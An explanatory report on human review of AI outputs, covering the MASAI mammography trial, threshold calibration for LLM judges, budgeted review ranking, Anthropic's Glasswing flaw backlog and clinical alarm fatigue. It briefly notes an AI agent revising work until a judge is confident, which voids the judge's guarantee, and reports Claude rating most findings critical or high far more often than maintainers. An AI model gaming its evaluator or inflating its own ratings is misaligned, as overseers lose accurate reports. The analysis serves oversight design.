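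The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI) trial tested this in Sweden's national screening programme. Between April 2021 and December 2022, it randomly assigned 105,934 women either to standard reading by two radiologists or to AI-supported screening. In the AI group, a commercial system called Transpara gave each scan a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the scans that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. Radiologists always decided whether to clear a scan or call the woman back for further tests.

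The workload and detection results below come from *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025). The last three rows come from *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026), which reports the main outcome the trial's designers had chosen in advance.

| | AI-supported | Two radiologists, no AI |
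|---|---|---|
| Women in the analysis | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The number of readings fell by 44%, because only 7.2% of the scans in the AI group received the top score. Screening found 338 cancers in that group and 262 in the other, with almost no difference in false alarms. Finding more cancers does not always help patients, since some grow too slowly to ever cause harm. Most of the additional cancers were small invasive ones that had not spread to the lymph nodes, and detections of the lowest grade of non-invasive cancer did not increase.

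Interval cancers are cancers that screening missed and doctors diagnosed before the next round, or within two years of a woman's last screening. Because many missed cancers eventually cause symptoms, researchers can count misses without rereading the scans that passed. The count is imperfect, since only 20–30% of interval cancers show highly suspicious signs on the earlier mammogram. Most organisations lack even an imperfect count, because a faulty letter or report may never cause a complaint that can be traced to it.

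The rate of interval cancers in the AI group was 0.88 times the rate in the other group, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. This ruled out an increase of 20% or more, which the designers had set beforehand as the condition for accepting the new procedure. But the interval includes 1, so the trial did not show that AI-supported screening reduces interval cancers. Sensitivity, the medical term for recall, was significantly higher in the AI group, mostly because screening found more cancers.

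Routing alone is unlikely to explain those additional cancers, because a procedure that only removed second readings would be expected to find fewer. The radiologists also saw the risk score of every scan and, for scores of 8 and above, marks around suspicious areas. Hernström and colleagues say they wanted the scores to make radiologists more alert when reading high-risk scans and less inclined to raise false alarms on low-risk ones. MASAI therefore supports using routing, scores and marks together, but it doesn't show that routing by itself improves accuracy. Routing probably provided most of the saving in work, and the scores and marks most of the gain in detection. The same 16 radiologists read the scans for both groups, using one AI system and one make of mammography machine, so results elsewhere may differ.

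### Where routing fails

The worst errors for a routing system are those the machine makes with high confidence, because no reviewer sees them. In the DeepMind study, the AI misjudged about 236 sentences, and about 125 of these were above the confidence threshold. Even if people had judged all 280 escalated sentences perfectly, combined accuracy could not have exceeded 93.5%. Training the raters or paying for more of them would not raise that limit. Reducing the high-confidence errors to a tolerable number would require escalating more sentences, and the AI would have judged most of the additional ones correctly.

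MASAI reduced this danger by having a radiologist read every scan, but whether a scan got a second reading still depended on the AI's score. Lång and colleagues cite earlier studies of the same version of Transpara in which 87–90% of the cancers that radiologists had found at screening received the top score, compared with only 45% of interval cancers. The AI was thus much better at recognising the cancers that radiologists already caught than the ones they had missed, and most of the missed cancers would have had just one reader.

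Calibration can hide errors of this kind. Suppose an LLM judge gives 1,000 customer letters a confidence of 90% and gets 900 of them right, so its confidence is perfectly calibrated on average. If 800 of the letters are about billing and 200 are about legal claims, it could be right on 97.5% of the billing letters and only 60% of the legal ones. A rule that accepts verdicts above 85% confidence would accept them all. Now suppose the firm enters a new market and half of its letters concern legal claims. The judge would be right on 79% of the letters it scores at 90%, even though its accuracy on each kind of letter hasn't changed.

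A newly deployed model usually faces some shift of this sort. The makers of Transpara had set its scores so that about a tenth of scans would fall at each level, but only 7.2% of scans in the trial reached the top level, so there were fewer second readings than the designers might have expected. A shift in the other direction could overwhelm the reviewers in a system with a fixed review budget.

Some models are poorly calibrated from the start. Raghu and colleagues had to convert their neural network's raw output before they could use it as a probability of error. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that Chow's rule no longer gives the best balance of errors and rejections when the probability estimates contain errors. The paper proposes a separate threshold for each class of item, which helps only with classes someone has thought to define.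 In the example of the letters, a stricter threshold for legal claims would escalate most of them without sending reviewers more billing letters.

Language models add a practical difficulty because developers can measure their confidence in several ways. A developer can ask the model to rate its confidence as a number, look at the probability it assigned to its answer, or run it repeatedly and count how often it gives the same answer, as Jain and colleagues did. Repeated runs show whether the answers vary, but a model that has misunderstood a topic may give the same wrong answer 50 times. Comparing its answers with a second model's might expose some of these errors, but not the ones that both models make.

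The choice of threshold can also mislead if a team tries many thresholds on one set of items and reports the best result, because that result will be partly luck. Jain and colleagues acknowledge that they chose 0.62 without using separate data. Their improvement probably isn't just luck, since a range of thresholds below 0.74 also beat the AI alone, and 0.62 worked again with the later ratings. But those ratings were of the same 1,918 sentences, so they do not show how the threshold would perform on new ones. Raghu and colleagues' finding that the algorithm made no errors on 44% of the images needs similar caution. They ranked the test images and then looked at how far down the ranking the first error came. On new images, it could come sooner.

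### Thresholds with a statistical guarantee

To avoid choosing a threshold that does well only by chance, an organisation can formally test thresholds on items that people have already judged. It might want an LLM judge to disagree with human reviewers on at most 10% of the verdicts the judge issues without escalation. The organisation first draws a random calibration sample from its ordinary work and has people judge every item. It then takes the strictest threshold on its list, say 99% confidence, and counts how often the judge and the people disagree on the items above that threshold.

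A small sample may show a low rate of disagreement by chance, so the organisation also calculates an upper bound, which is the highest true rate that remains plausible given the count. With 10 disagreements in 200 items, the observed rate is 5% and the 95% upper bound is about 8%, so the threshold passes. With 2 disagreements in 40 items, the observed rate is the same, but the upper bound is about 15%, so the threshold fails.

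If the strictest threshold passes, the organisation tests the next strictest, and continues until one fails. It then uses the last threshold that passed. Testing in a fixed order and stopping at the first failure prevents it from picking a lucky threshold out of many. It can end up with a threshold that is too lenient only if the first such threshold on its list passes, and the chance of that is at most 5%. So, with at least 95% probability, the judge will disagree with people on no more than 10% of the items it keeps.

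A cheap judge can escalate items below its threshold to a more expensive judge, which sends a reviewer only those it cannot settle. The second judge needs its own threshold, which the organisation should calibrate on items the first judge has escalated. Those items are harder than average, so a threshold based on ordinary items would probably be too lenient. Using two thresholds also gives two chances for a bad threshold to pass, so each needs a stricter test to keep the overall risk at 5%.

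The mathematical guarantee about errors holds even if the judge's confidence scores are uncalibrated or useless. With useless scores, however, the procedure would maintain that guarantee by escalating nearly everything, which could leave reviewers with more work than they can handle.

The guarantee requires new items to come from the same population as the calibration sample. If the firm in the earlier example calibrated its judge when a fifth of the letters were about legal claims, the guarantee would lapse once that share grew to half. It would also lapse if an AI agent kept revising its work until the judge was confident, because the items that got through would no longer resemble those in the sample. The organisation then has to collect new human judgements and reset the threshold. It will only know to do this if it keeps checking some of the items the judge accepts.

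The 10% limit is also an average over everything the judge keeps, so the judge can meet it while being wrong on 40% of legal claims if it is nearly perfect on billing. The limit also treats a trivial disagreement the same as a disastrous one. Each kind of item can have a separate guarantee, but each guarantee needs its own calibration sample, and collecting 200 examples of a rare kind may take years.

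Finally, the guarantee concerns agreement with people, who may be wrong. In the DeepMind study, the human majority matched the correct labels on only 80.6% of the sentences. Calibrating a judge against that majority would count many of its verdicts as errors when it was right and the people were wrong. For tasks like this one, where the machine is already more accurate than people, the calibration labels have to come from better reviewers than those who handle the daily escalations.

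## Choosing what to review when hours are fixed

The routing rule in the last section considers each item separately and sends it to a person whenever avoiding errors is worth more than the cost of review. If 1,000 letters a day pass that test and reviewers have time for only 200, the rule doesn't determine which 200 they should read. Reading one letter now means leaving another unread, so the organisation has to rank them.

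The budget then determines the cut-off. If the 200th letter on the ranked list is expected to save $60, reviewers skip a letter expected to save $40, even though reading it costs only $10. They might review the same letter on a day with fewer letters.

### Scoring the value of a review

The obvious way to rank items is by the chance that they are faulty, as Meta's Diff Risk Score does for code changes. Park, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Is Not Review Value*, argue that three other quantities matter too. For answers written by a language model, they propose the score

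review value = r × c × h / q

where r is the probability that the answer is wrong, c is how easily a reviewer could correct it, h is the impact of the error, and q is the cost of the review. Ease of correction is the product of two numbers between 0 and 1. One measures whether the available evidence shows what needs changing, and the other whether there is a single clear way to change it.

Suppose an AI assistant answers questions about company accounts. One answer very probably overstates what a report supports (r = 0.9). The error would be serious (h = 2), but the report gives a reviewer little help in rewording the answer (c = 0.1). Another answer has an even chance of misquoting a figure (r = 0.5). That error would matter less (h = 1), but a reviewer could correct it immediately from the cited table (c = 1). If both reviews take equally long, the overstatement scores 0.9 × 0.1 × 2 = 0.18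 and the figure scores 0.5 × 1 × 1 = 0.5. A reviewer with time for only one would check the overstatement if ranking by risk, but the figure if ranking by value.

The score equals the expected benefit of a review only if the probabilities are calibrated, an impact of 2 is twice as bad as an impact of 1, and the harms of separate errors add up. Park and colleagues do not claim that real deployments meet these conditions.

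Any such ranking also needs a good estimate of r. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) tested rankings on financial questions, with review limited to 20% of the answers. Rankings that used only the model's output caught 7–25% of the confidently wrong answers, compared with about 20% for random selection. Rankings that used classifiers trained on the model's internal states caught 26–40%. Most customers of commercial models cannot see those internal states, so they would have to use the weaker rankings based on output.

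### When some reviews take longer

Dividing by cost gives the benefit per hour, and sorting by that figure works well if every review is short. It can go wrong when reviews are long. Suppose a team has ten hours and three possible reviews:

| Review | Hours | Expected benefit | Benefit per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | $600 | $100 |
| B | 5 | $450 | $90 |
| C | 5 | $450 | $90 |

Sorting puts A first, and neither B nor C fits into the remaining four hours, so the team gains $600. It would gain $900 by skipping A and reviewing B and C. Computer scientists call this a knapsack problem, after the task of packing the most valuable set of objects into a bag of limited size.

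Working down the sorted list can fall short of the best possible selection, but always by less than the benefit of the first review that doesn't fit. This loss is negligible for people who check hundreds of five-minute items a day. A security team that can do only four or five long reviews a month should instead compare whole combinations of reviews, which software can do easily for a list that short.

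### What ranking by value leaves unreviewed

Park and colleagues tested their score on 720 answers built from two public datasets, one about financial reports and one about scientific claims. Half were correct, and the other 360 each contained one of five kinds of artificial error. The budget allowed for reviewing 20% of the answers, or 144.

The study measured the share of wrong answers that nobody reviewed and the share still exposed after repair. An answer counted as repaired only if the ranking selected it for review and the data contained a definite correction.

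| Ranking | Wrong answers unreviewed | Wrong answers still exposed after repair |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.800 | 0.911 |
| By risk | 0.605 | 0.881 |
| By review value | 0.600 | 0.716 |
| Best possible | 0.600 | 0.600 |

The two rankings nearly tie in the middle column because both selected almost nothing but wrong answers. With 144 reviews and 360 wrong answers, at least 216 wrong answers, or 60%, must go unreviewed, and both rankings came close to that limit. However, ranking by risk selected only about 43 answers that the data could repair, while ranking by value selected about 102.

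The extra repairs came at the expense of errors that are hard to fix:

| Kind of error | Assumed ease of correction | Assumed impact | Share unreviewed when ranking by value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong number | 1.00 | 1 | 6.7% |
| Reversed direction | 0.81 | 1 | 50% |
| Unsupported addition | 0.42 | 2 | 78.3% |
| Wrong conclusion | 0.20 | 3 | 62.5% |
| Scope distortion | 0.09 | 2 | 100% |

A scope distortion stretches a claim beyond what the evidence covers, for example by applying a result about one group of patients to all patients. Every one of these errors went unreviewed. The formula made that very likely, because an answer certain to contain a scope distortion scores only 1 × 0.09 × 2 = 0.18, less than an answer with a 20% chance of a wrong number. When Park and colleagues weighted errors by impact, ranking by value left 0.668 of the total unreviewed, compared with 0.549 for ranking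 by risk. An organisation mainly concerned with serious errors would therefore have done better to rank by risk.

An organisation could reserve some of its review hours for the hard cases. It could also define ease of correction, c, more broadly. Park and colleagues credit only corrections that the data supply, but a reviewer who cannot reword a misleading answer can often withdraw it or add a warning. If reviewers have that power, c should be high for any error they can recognise, and scope distortions would rank higher for review.

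The size of the improvement also depends on assumptions. Park and colleagues chose the ease scores themselves and based their rules for what counts as repairable on the same kinds of error, which gave a ranking that used those scores a built-in advantage. When they raised both components of every ease score by 0.2, the advantage disappeared, and ranking by value left 0.888 of wrong answers exposed, compared with 0.881 for ranking by risk. With random changes of up to 0.3, ranking by value still did better 84% of the time. To use the score on real work, an organisation would need to record how often its reviewers correct each kind of error.

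### Reviews that can change a decision

Some reviews add information without changing what anyone does. *Residual Expertise Is Not Decision Value* (Shah, Mandal and Azhar, 2026) measures the value of a review by how much better the final action is, on average, than the action the model would have chosen alone.

For example, suppose a model gives a patient a 30% chance of having a disease. A radiologist's reading would raise this to 70% in a third of such cases and lower it to 10% in the rest. If treating a healthy person is as bad as leaving a sick one untreated, the hospital should treat anyone whose chance is above 50%. It would then treat the patients raised to 70%, whom it would otherwise have left untreated, and reviewing 100 patients like this one would prevent about 13 mistakes. If treating a healthy person is instead five times as bad, the hospital should treat only patients whose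 chance is above 83%. Neither reading would then change the decision, so the review has no value even though it is just as informative.

Shah and colleagues compared an X-ray model with five radiologists on 500 chest X-rays and examined the 10% of cases where radiologist and model disagreed most. They estimated that a review had no value in 11% of these cases when both kinds of mistake were equally bad, and in 97% at the 83% threshold. At that threshold, sending radiologists the cases on which they disagree most with the model would waste nearly all the review hours.

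A simple alternative is to review the cases closest to the threshold. Shah and colleagues' score also predicts the radiologist's likely reading. It made better use of scarce reviews than the simple rule where readings often changed the action, but the simple rule worked about as well where they rarely did.

*Allocate Marginal Reviews to Borderline Papers Using LLM Comparative Ranking* (Epstein, Dwaraknath and colleagues, 2026) applies similar reasoning to scientific conferences. A large conference typically guarantees each paper three or four reviews and has some reviewer time left over. Epstein and colleagues would give the spare reviews to papers near the line between acceptance and rejection, where another opinion is most likely to change the outcome. It is difficult to identify those papers before anyone has read them.

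They propose having a language model compare papers in pairs and pick the better one. A standard statistical method, the Bradley–Terry model, then gives each paper a score θ such that

probability that paper i beats paper j = e^θᵢ / (e^θᵢ + e^θⱼ)

The model's scores rank all the papers, and the organisers give an extra review to those near the expected acceptance line. People still make every decision, without seeing the model's ranking. Epstein and colleagues would also assign some extra reviews at random, so that a fourth review does not reveal that a paper is borderline.

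Epstein and colleagues tried the ranking on 1,000 papers submitted to ICLR, a machine-learning conference, in 2025. The 20,000 comparisons cost about $120. Of the 300 papers that the model placed in the borderline band, 41% were borderline according to the conference's decisions and scores, compared with 30% for a random choice. They also estimated that losing one review would change the decision 2.4 percentage points more often for borderline papers than for others (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 4.5).

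At a conference with 30,000 papers and 9,000 spare reviews, the model's ranking would send about 990 more of those reviews to borderline papers than random assignment would. Multiplying that by 2.4% gives about 24 improved decisions. The confidence interval for that percentage alone gives a range of 3 to 45 decisions.

Even 24 may be too high, because the calculation counts every changed decision as an improvement. A mistake about a borderline paper may also do little harm, since the paper that takes its place is probably about as good. Rejecting an outstanding paper would be worse. Epstein and colleagues treat finding the very best papers as a separate task for a later stage, but that stage can't help a paper that reviewers have already rejected. The main argument for the proposal is that it needs no additional reviewer time and the ranking would cost only about $3,600.

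### Sharing cases among several reviewers

A team with several reviewers also has to decide who reviews each item. Assigning each item to the person most likely to judge it correctly fails if one person is best at everything, because that person would get all the work.

Suppose Ana and Ben can each take one more fraud alert today. Ana has a 95% chance of judging a forged-document alert correctly and a 90% chance on a false-address alert. Ben's chances are 90% and 60%. If Ana takes the forged document, where she is more accurate, and Ben takes the false address, they make 1.55 correct decisions on average. If they swap, the average rises to 1.80, because Ana's advantage over Ben is 30 percentage points on the false address and only 5 on the forged document.

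*Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (Alves, Leitão and colleagues, 2024) automates this choice with a system called DeCCaF. The system estimates the probability that each analyst, or the automated classifier, will judge each alert correctly. Optimisation software then searches for the assignments with the highest sum of these probabilities, without exceeding anyone's limit. The limits apply to each batch, such as a day's alerts, because a workload that balances over a month can still overwhelm people on some days. To train the system, a bank needs the right answer for each past alert but only one analyst's decision on it, so it doesn't have to pay the whole team to judge the same alerts.

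In tests by Alves and colleagues with simulated bank-account applications and nine simulated analysts, DeCCaF reduced the cost of mistakes by 8.4% on average. In five of six scenarios, it was significantly better than a method that gives each alert to the highest-rated analyst who still has capacity. In the sixth, it had no clear advantage even over random assignment. The simulated analysts' errors followed a formula, and real analysts may be harder to predict.

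Such a system can also make good analysts look bad to a manager who compares error rates, because sending the hardest cases to the best analyst raises that analyst's error rate. Alves and colleagues suggest occasionally giving everyone some randomly chosen cases, which allows a fair comparison and supplies new data for retraining.

DeCCaF assigns a whole batch at once, but many items arrive one by one. A reviewer who accepts a case now may be busy when a more important one arrives. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) therefore considers the current queue when deciding whether to escalate an item, so the same item could be worth escalating when the queue is short but not when it is long. *Learning to Assign Prediction Tasks to Agents with Capacity Constraints* (2026) addresses the related problem of learning what each reviewer is good at while assigning work within each reviewer's long-run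 workload limit.

### A backlog of software flaws

Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for finding security flaws with its Claude models, has produced a queue that outsiders can inspect. The models search open-source software, and outside security firms check some of the results before Anthropic reports them to the maintainers, the people who look after each program. Anthropic (2026) gives these counts for 2 November 2026:

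| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 37,966 |
| Examined by outside firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 |
| Fixed by maintainers | 629 |

Anthropic describes human checking as "the rate limiting step" and acknowledges that some confirmed flaws remain unreported for lack of capacity.

*After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), by VulnCheck, which sells data on software flaws, counts 217 findings marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger, far fewer than Anthropic's figure of 629. Poireault's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) lists another 4,866 findings that maintainers had received. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) explains that Anthropic's figure includes every reported flaw for which maintainers have released a fix, while the lower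 count includes only those with the status "fixed" in the ledger.

Findings increased faster than fixes by both VulnCheck's and Anthropic's counts of fixes. Between early September and November, the number of findings rose by 11,813, while fixes rose by 15 in VulnCheck's count and 208 in Anthropic's. The second increase is measured from a September count of 421. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) reports that September figure. Some of the gap exists because patches take time to write.

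Reporting flaws without an outside check shortens the queue for outside reviewers but leaves maintainers with more reports to check. Anthropic sent 3,225 of its 5,087 reports to maintainers this way. According to Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026), the company had manually reviewed only about 6,000 of more than 29,000 candidates when it launched an opt-in scanning service in October. Poireault reports that Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the data-transfer program curl, examined 34 reports from Anthropic and found that 19 were not vulnerabilities. The outside firms had confirmed 94.2% of the findings they examined, but they examined only 17% of the total, and they counted as valid both duplicates and flaws that maintainers do not intend to fix.

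With so many candidates, the order of checking matters. Anthropic prioritizes findings of critical or high severity, but Claude's own ratings are little help in identifying them. Among findings that both Claude and the maintainers had rated, Garrity found that Claude rated 91.5% critical or high, while the maintainers rated only 51.3% that way. Reviewers need another way to decide where to start, because Claude gives nearly all findings a top rating.

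Findings can also lose their value while they wait for review. Garrity found 18 flaws that maintainers had patched before Anthropic reported them, and VulnCheck's count of duplicates rose from 2 in September to 1,670 in November. Park and colleagues' score has no term for waiting. Checking a flaw adds little if another researcher is about to report it, but becomes more urgent if an attacker is about to find it.

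Finding more flaws helps only if some deserve attention more than those the reviewers would otherwise have checked, while making reports quicker to verify helps with every report. KIberblick, which runs its own, much smaller scanner, checks every finding before reporting it and includes evidence that maintainers can follow. It says that maintainers have fixed 80% of the 120 flaws it has reported. But the checking takes its staff time, which limits how many flaws they can report.

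## False alarms and tired reviewers

A review budget measured in hours doesn't account for how well reviewers check during each hour. A nurse may answer the hundredth alarm of a shift more slowly than the first, and a programmer who has just dismissed twenty false warnings may not read the next one. If reviewers become less careful as flags multiply, an automated evaluator that flags more faults can cause them to catch fewer. Most of the evidence comes from hospitals, where staff have worked with automated alarms for decades.

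### Alarms in intensive care

For *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices* (2014), Drew, Harris and colleagues recorded every alarm from the bedside monitors in five San Francisco intensive care units throughout March 2013. The monitors produced 2.56 million alarms for 461 patients. Most appeared only as text on a screen, but 381,560 made a sound. Each occupied bed averaged 187 audible alarms a day, or about one every eight minutes.

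Four nurse scientists judged 12,671 alarms of six kinds that warn of an abnormal heart rhythm, and found that 88.8% were false. The share ranged from 32% for ventricular fibrillation, in which the heart quivers instead of pumping, to 97% for an abnormally slow rhythm. One patient, whose heartbeat registered only weakly on most of the monitor's channels, produced 45% of the alarms. Even if all of that patient's alarms were false, about 80% of the others were false too. *Improving the Safety, Effectiveness, and Efficiency of Clinical Alarm Systems* reports that other research has found between 86% and 99.5% of alarms from such monitors to be false.

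True alarms can also waste time. Under the guidelines Drew and colleagues cite, ventricular tachycardia (a run of fast heartbeats) needs treatment in hospital only if it lasts at least 30 seconds. They counted 168 true alarms for it, excluding one patient whose implanted device was already stopping each episode, and only 12 of the episodes lasted that long. A monitor that waited 30 seconds before sounding would have spared nurses the other 156 alarms, but staff would have learned of the 12 long episodes, all life-threatening, 30 seconds late. Waiting 10 seconds would still have removed 85% of the tachycardia alarms.

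Drew and colleagues measured how many alarms the nurses received, but not how the nurses responded. *Clinical Alarms in a Gynaecological Surgical Unit* reports that more alarms are generally believed to cause more alarm fatigue, but that there is no good evidence on the size of the effect and no agreement on how to measure it.

### Distrust, declining vigilance and rare faults

Alarm fatigue is the tendency to respond less to alarms after receiving many, most of them false or unimportant. Discussions of it often conflate three effects with different causes and remedies: distrust of unreliable alarms, declining vigilance during long sessions, and a tendency to overlook rare targets.

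People come to distrust an alarm when they learn from experience that it is usually wrong. Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, suggest that people may respond in proportion to how often responding proves worthwhile, which psychologists call probability matching. In the 10,000-item example, 90 of the 585 flags (15.4%) were correct. If reviewers opened only that share of the flags and couldn't tell in advance which were correct, they would see about 14 of the 90 flagged faults.

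Some staff start to ignore alarms altogether. *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults*, a review of research on wearable monitors, found mainly negative effects of alerts in 30 of the 48 studies that examined them. In some of the studies, hospital staff had deliberately disabled or avoided the alarms because of earlier experience with them. Rest won't restore trust in an unreliable alarm, so the remedy is to make the alarms more reliable.

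Reviewers become less vigilant during a long stretch of checking, even if every flag deserves attention. Zhang and colleagues cite a 1997 study of mammography in which radiologists' recall fell from 78% to 66% over 100 consecutive readings. More accurate flags would not prevent this kind of decline, but shorter sessions might.

Even a fresh reviewer who has never had a false alarm can easily miss rare faults. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) asked people to look for objects in cluttered images. Participants missed 7% of the objects when half the images contained one, but 30% when only one in a hundred did. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect. One explanation is that people who seldom find anything stop searching sooner.

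Flagging should reduce the low-prevalence effect, because it raises the share of reviewed items that are faulty. In the example, that share rises from 1% to 15.4%. The effect should be stronger for anyone who checks the items the evaluator has passed, since only about one in 940 of those is faulty. If these checkers miss some of the faults, their audit will overstate the evaluator's recall.

The three effects can also occur together. Someone who works through hundreds of poor flags may distrust them, grow tired and stop expecting to find a fault. When a nurse does not answer an alarm, the record rarely shows which of these was the reason.

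### Doctors who override drug alerts

Prescribing software records responses in more detail. When a doctor orders a drug that could interact with another or cause an allergic reaction, the software shows an alert, and the doctor can change the order or override the alert. In *Overriding of drug safety alerts in computerized physician order entry*, a 2006 review of 17 papers, van der Sijs and colleagues found that doctors overrode between 49% and 96% of most kinds of safety alert, but only about a quarter of serious overdose alerts. The rates have changed little since. In *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems*, hospital doctors overrode 92% of 7,098 alerts about drug interactions.

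Many overrides are good decisions. In two of the studies that van der Sijs and colleagues reviewed, 36.5% and 39% of the alerts were false. Even a correct alert may describe a risk worth taking, for instance when a patient has no good alternative and the doctor can watch for side effects. When one panel of experts examined cases in which doctors had overridden a valid alert, it agreed with the doctors 95.6% of the time. Other researchers have judged doctors more harshly. Fierce Healthcare reported one such study under the headline *Study: Half of CDS prescription alert overrides are inappropriate*. We therefore can't tell from an override rate alone how much good advice doctors ignore.

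Ancker and colleagues studied why doctors and nurse practitioners stop responding to software reminders. They analysed three and a half years of records from 112 clinicians at a network of health centres in and around New York. The clinicians had received 1.27 million reminders about recommended care, such as vaccinations and cancer screening, and a typical clinician accepted about a fifth of those they received.

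For each additional reminder clinicians received per visit, they were 30% less likely to accept any one reminder. Acceptance was also 10% lower for every five-percentage-point increase in the share of reminders that repeated an earlier one for the same patient. The number of patients or visits a clinician handled made no measurable difference. The decline therefore seems to depend more on the number and repetition of reminders than on how busy the clinician is.

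A 30% decline in the acceptance rate is large enough to cancel the benefit of an extra reminder. Suppose a clinician receives three reminders per visit and accepts 20% of them, or 0.60 per visit. If a fourth reminder lowers that rate by 30%, to 14%, the clinician accepts 0.56 per visit, slightly fewer than before.

This calculation assumes that the extra reminders caused the decline, which the study could not establish. Ancker and colleagues compared clinicians who received different numbers of reminders, without changing the number themselves. They adjusted for how many illnesses each clinician's patients had, but the clinicians with the most reminders may also have received less useful ones. One result was in the opposite direction, since clinicians who received more drug alerts per visit accepted more of the reminders. Clinicians accepted fewer than 1% of the drug alerts themselves, so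 that rate had almost no room to decline.

Ancker and colleagues also tested whether clinicians gradually stop noticing a reminder after its launch. They followed six new reminders for at least six months each, and only one, for flu vaccination in older patients, showed an early peak and then a fall. Many of those patients had probably been vaccinated elsewhere by the end of the season. But in an earlier experiment they cite, doctors' response rate to alerts about recruiting patients for a clinical trial fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks.

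The 2006 review found no visible relationship between the number of alerts and the share that doctors overrode. But it compared only a few studies, which covered different software and kinds of alert. The clinicians in Ancker and colleagues' study all used one system in one organisation, so its results are better evidence on the effect of alert volume.

### Harm to patients

Distrust of alarms is the only one of the three effects that has been linked to patients' deaths in the cases described here. In 2010 a patient at a well-known American medical centre had a cardiac arrest after several alarms for a low heart rate. Nobody working on the unit that day recalled hearing them. The federal agency that investigated, quoted by Drew and colleagues, concluded that alarm fatigue had contributed to the patient's death.

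Fierce Healthcare describes a case from the journal *Pediatrics* involving a two-year-old boy with a recorded allergy to a group of antibiotics. Staff overrode more than 100 allergy alerts to give him other medicines. When a new allergy alert appeared, they no longer paid attention, and he went on receiving an unsuitable drug. His condition worsened and he later died.

Such investigations show that alarm fatigue has very likely harmed patients, but they have no comparison group, so they can't establish how often this happens. They also can't fully separate distrust from tiredness, because staff who miss an alarm may have learned to disregard it or may have been at work too long.

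Van der Sijs and colleagues found three studies that tracked patients after an override. Adverse events occurred after 2.3%, 2.5% and 6% of the overridden alerts. Two of the studies also judged whether the events were preventable, and found preventable events after 0.8% of overrides in one study and none in the other. Most overrides therefore did no harm, although a rate of 0.8% would still mean 80 preventable events for every 10,000 overrides.

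The mammography and image-search figures on declining vigilance and the low-prevalence effect show changes in what people detect. A radiologist who misses a cancer can harm the patient, but neither figure measures that harm.

Trials that remove alarms provide better evidence on whether fewer alarms help. *The effect of computerised decision support alerts tailored to intensive care* (2024) reports a stepped-wedge trial in which nine Dutch intensive care units switched, at different times and in random order, to drug-interaction alerts tailored to their clinical relevance in intensive care. After the switch, the units gave 12% fewer high-risk drug combinations (95% confidence interval 5% to 18%). This change in treatment is stronger evidence than a change in how often doctors click "accept", but the main result still counts risky combinations, most of which may have done no harm.

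A trial of bed alarms, which sound when a patient at risk of falling gets up, had a less clear result. In *Investigating the effectiveness of mobilisation alarms to prevent hospital falls using disinvestment*, Pu, Stephen and colleagues (2025) asked 18 wards in Melbourne either to use far fewer alarms or to stop using them. Hospital representatives had decided beforehand that the alarms would be worth their costs only if they prevented at least two falls per 1,000 occupied bed days.

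| | Fewer alarms | No alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated change in falls per 1,000 bed-days | +0.22 | +0.90 |
| Highest plausible increase | just under 2.00 | 3.68 |
| Months in which wards met their target for alarm use | 22 of 45 | 29 of 45 |

Using fewer alarms narrowly passed the test, but removing all of them did not. Patients on the wards that removed alarms reported less disturbed sleep. The wards often missed their targets, which would make any effect on falls harder to detect.

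Neither change clearly reduced falls. Nurses with fewer alarms may have responded no better to the remaining ones, or their responses may have prevented few falls. Pu and colleagues cite observations in which nurses who were not already in the room took an average of 65 seconds to arrive, which is often too late to stop a fall. The Dutch alerts appeared before a patient received the drug, so doctors still had time to act on them.

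Most other research measures little beyond the number of alarms. *Improving the Quality of Nursing Care Through Clinical Alarm Management* reviewed nine studies of alarm management in intensive care. The programmes mostly reduced the number of alarms and alarm fatigue, but few of the studies measured what happened to patients. Ong, Vidanes and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Noise and Alarm Burden in Adult Intensive Care Units*, similarly found little direct evidence on whether patients are monitored better in quieter units.

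### How precise a flag must be

An organisation that wants reviewers to keep trusting its flags needs to know how many false alarms it can afford. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, give a formula for this. They used it at OpenAI in designing an AI system that comments on code changes. Let p be the chance that a flag is correct, S what a correct flag saves, h the cost of checking any flag, and F the extra cost of a false alarm, such as broken concentration or an unnecessary repair. The average value of a flag is then

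p × S − h − (1 − p) × F

Collecting the terms that contain p gives p × (S + F) − (h + F), which is positive when

p > (h + F) / (S + F)

The average of p across a set of flags is the set's precision, so the right-hand side is the lowest precision at which the flags are worth checking.

Suppose a correct flag saves 60 minutes of later work, checking a flag takes 10 minutes, and a false alarm wastes another 5. Checking flags then saves time only if the evaluator's precision exceeds 15/65, or about 23%. The evaluator in the 10,000-item example has a precision of 15.4%, which is below that threshold. Its 90 correct flags would save 90 hours, but checking all 585 flags would take 97.5 hours and the false alarms would waste another 41. The team would be about 49 hours better off if it ignored every flag.

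The original example allowed only five minutes for each check. At that speed, the required precision falls to 10/65, or 15.4%, and the evaluator breaks even. Making flags quicker to check, for example by having the evaluator point to the faulty line of code, can therefore help as much as making them more accurate.

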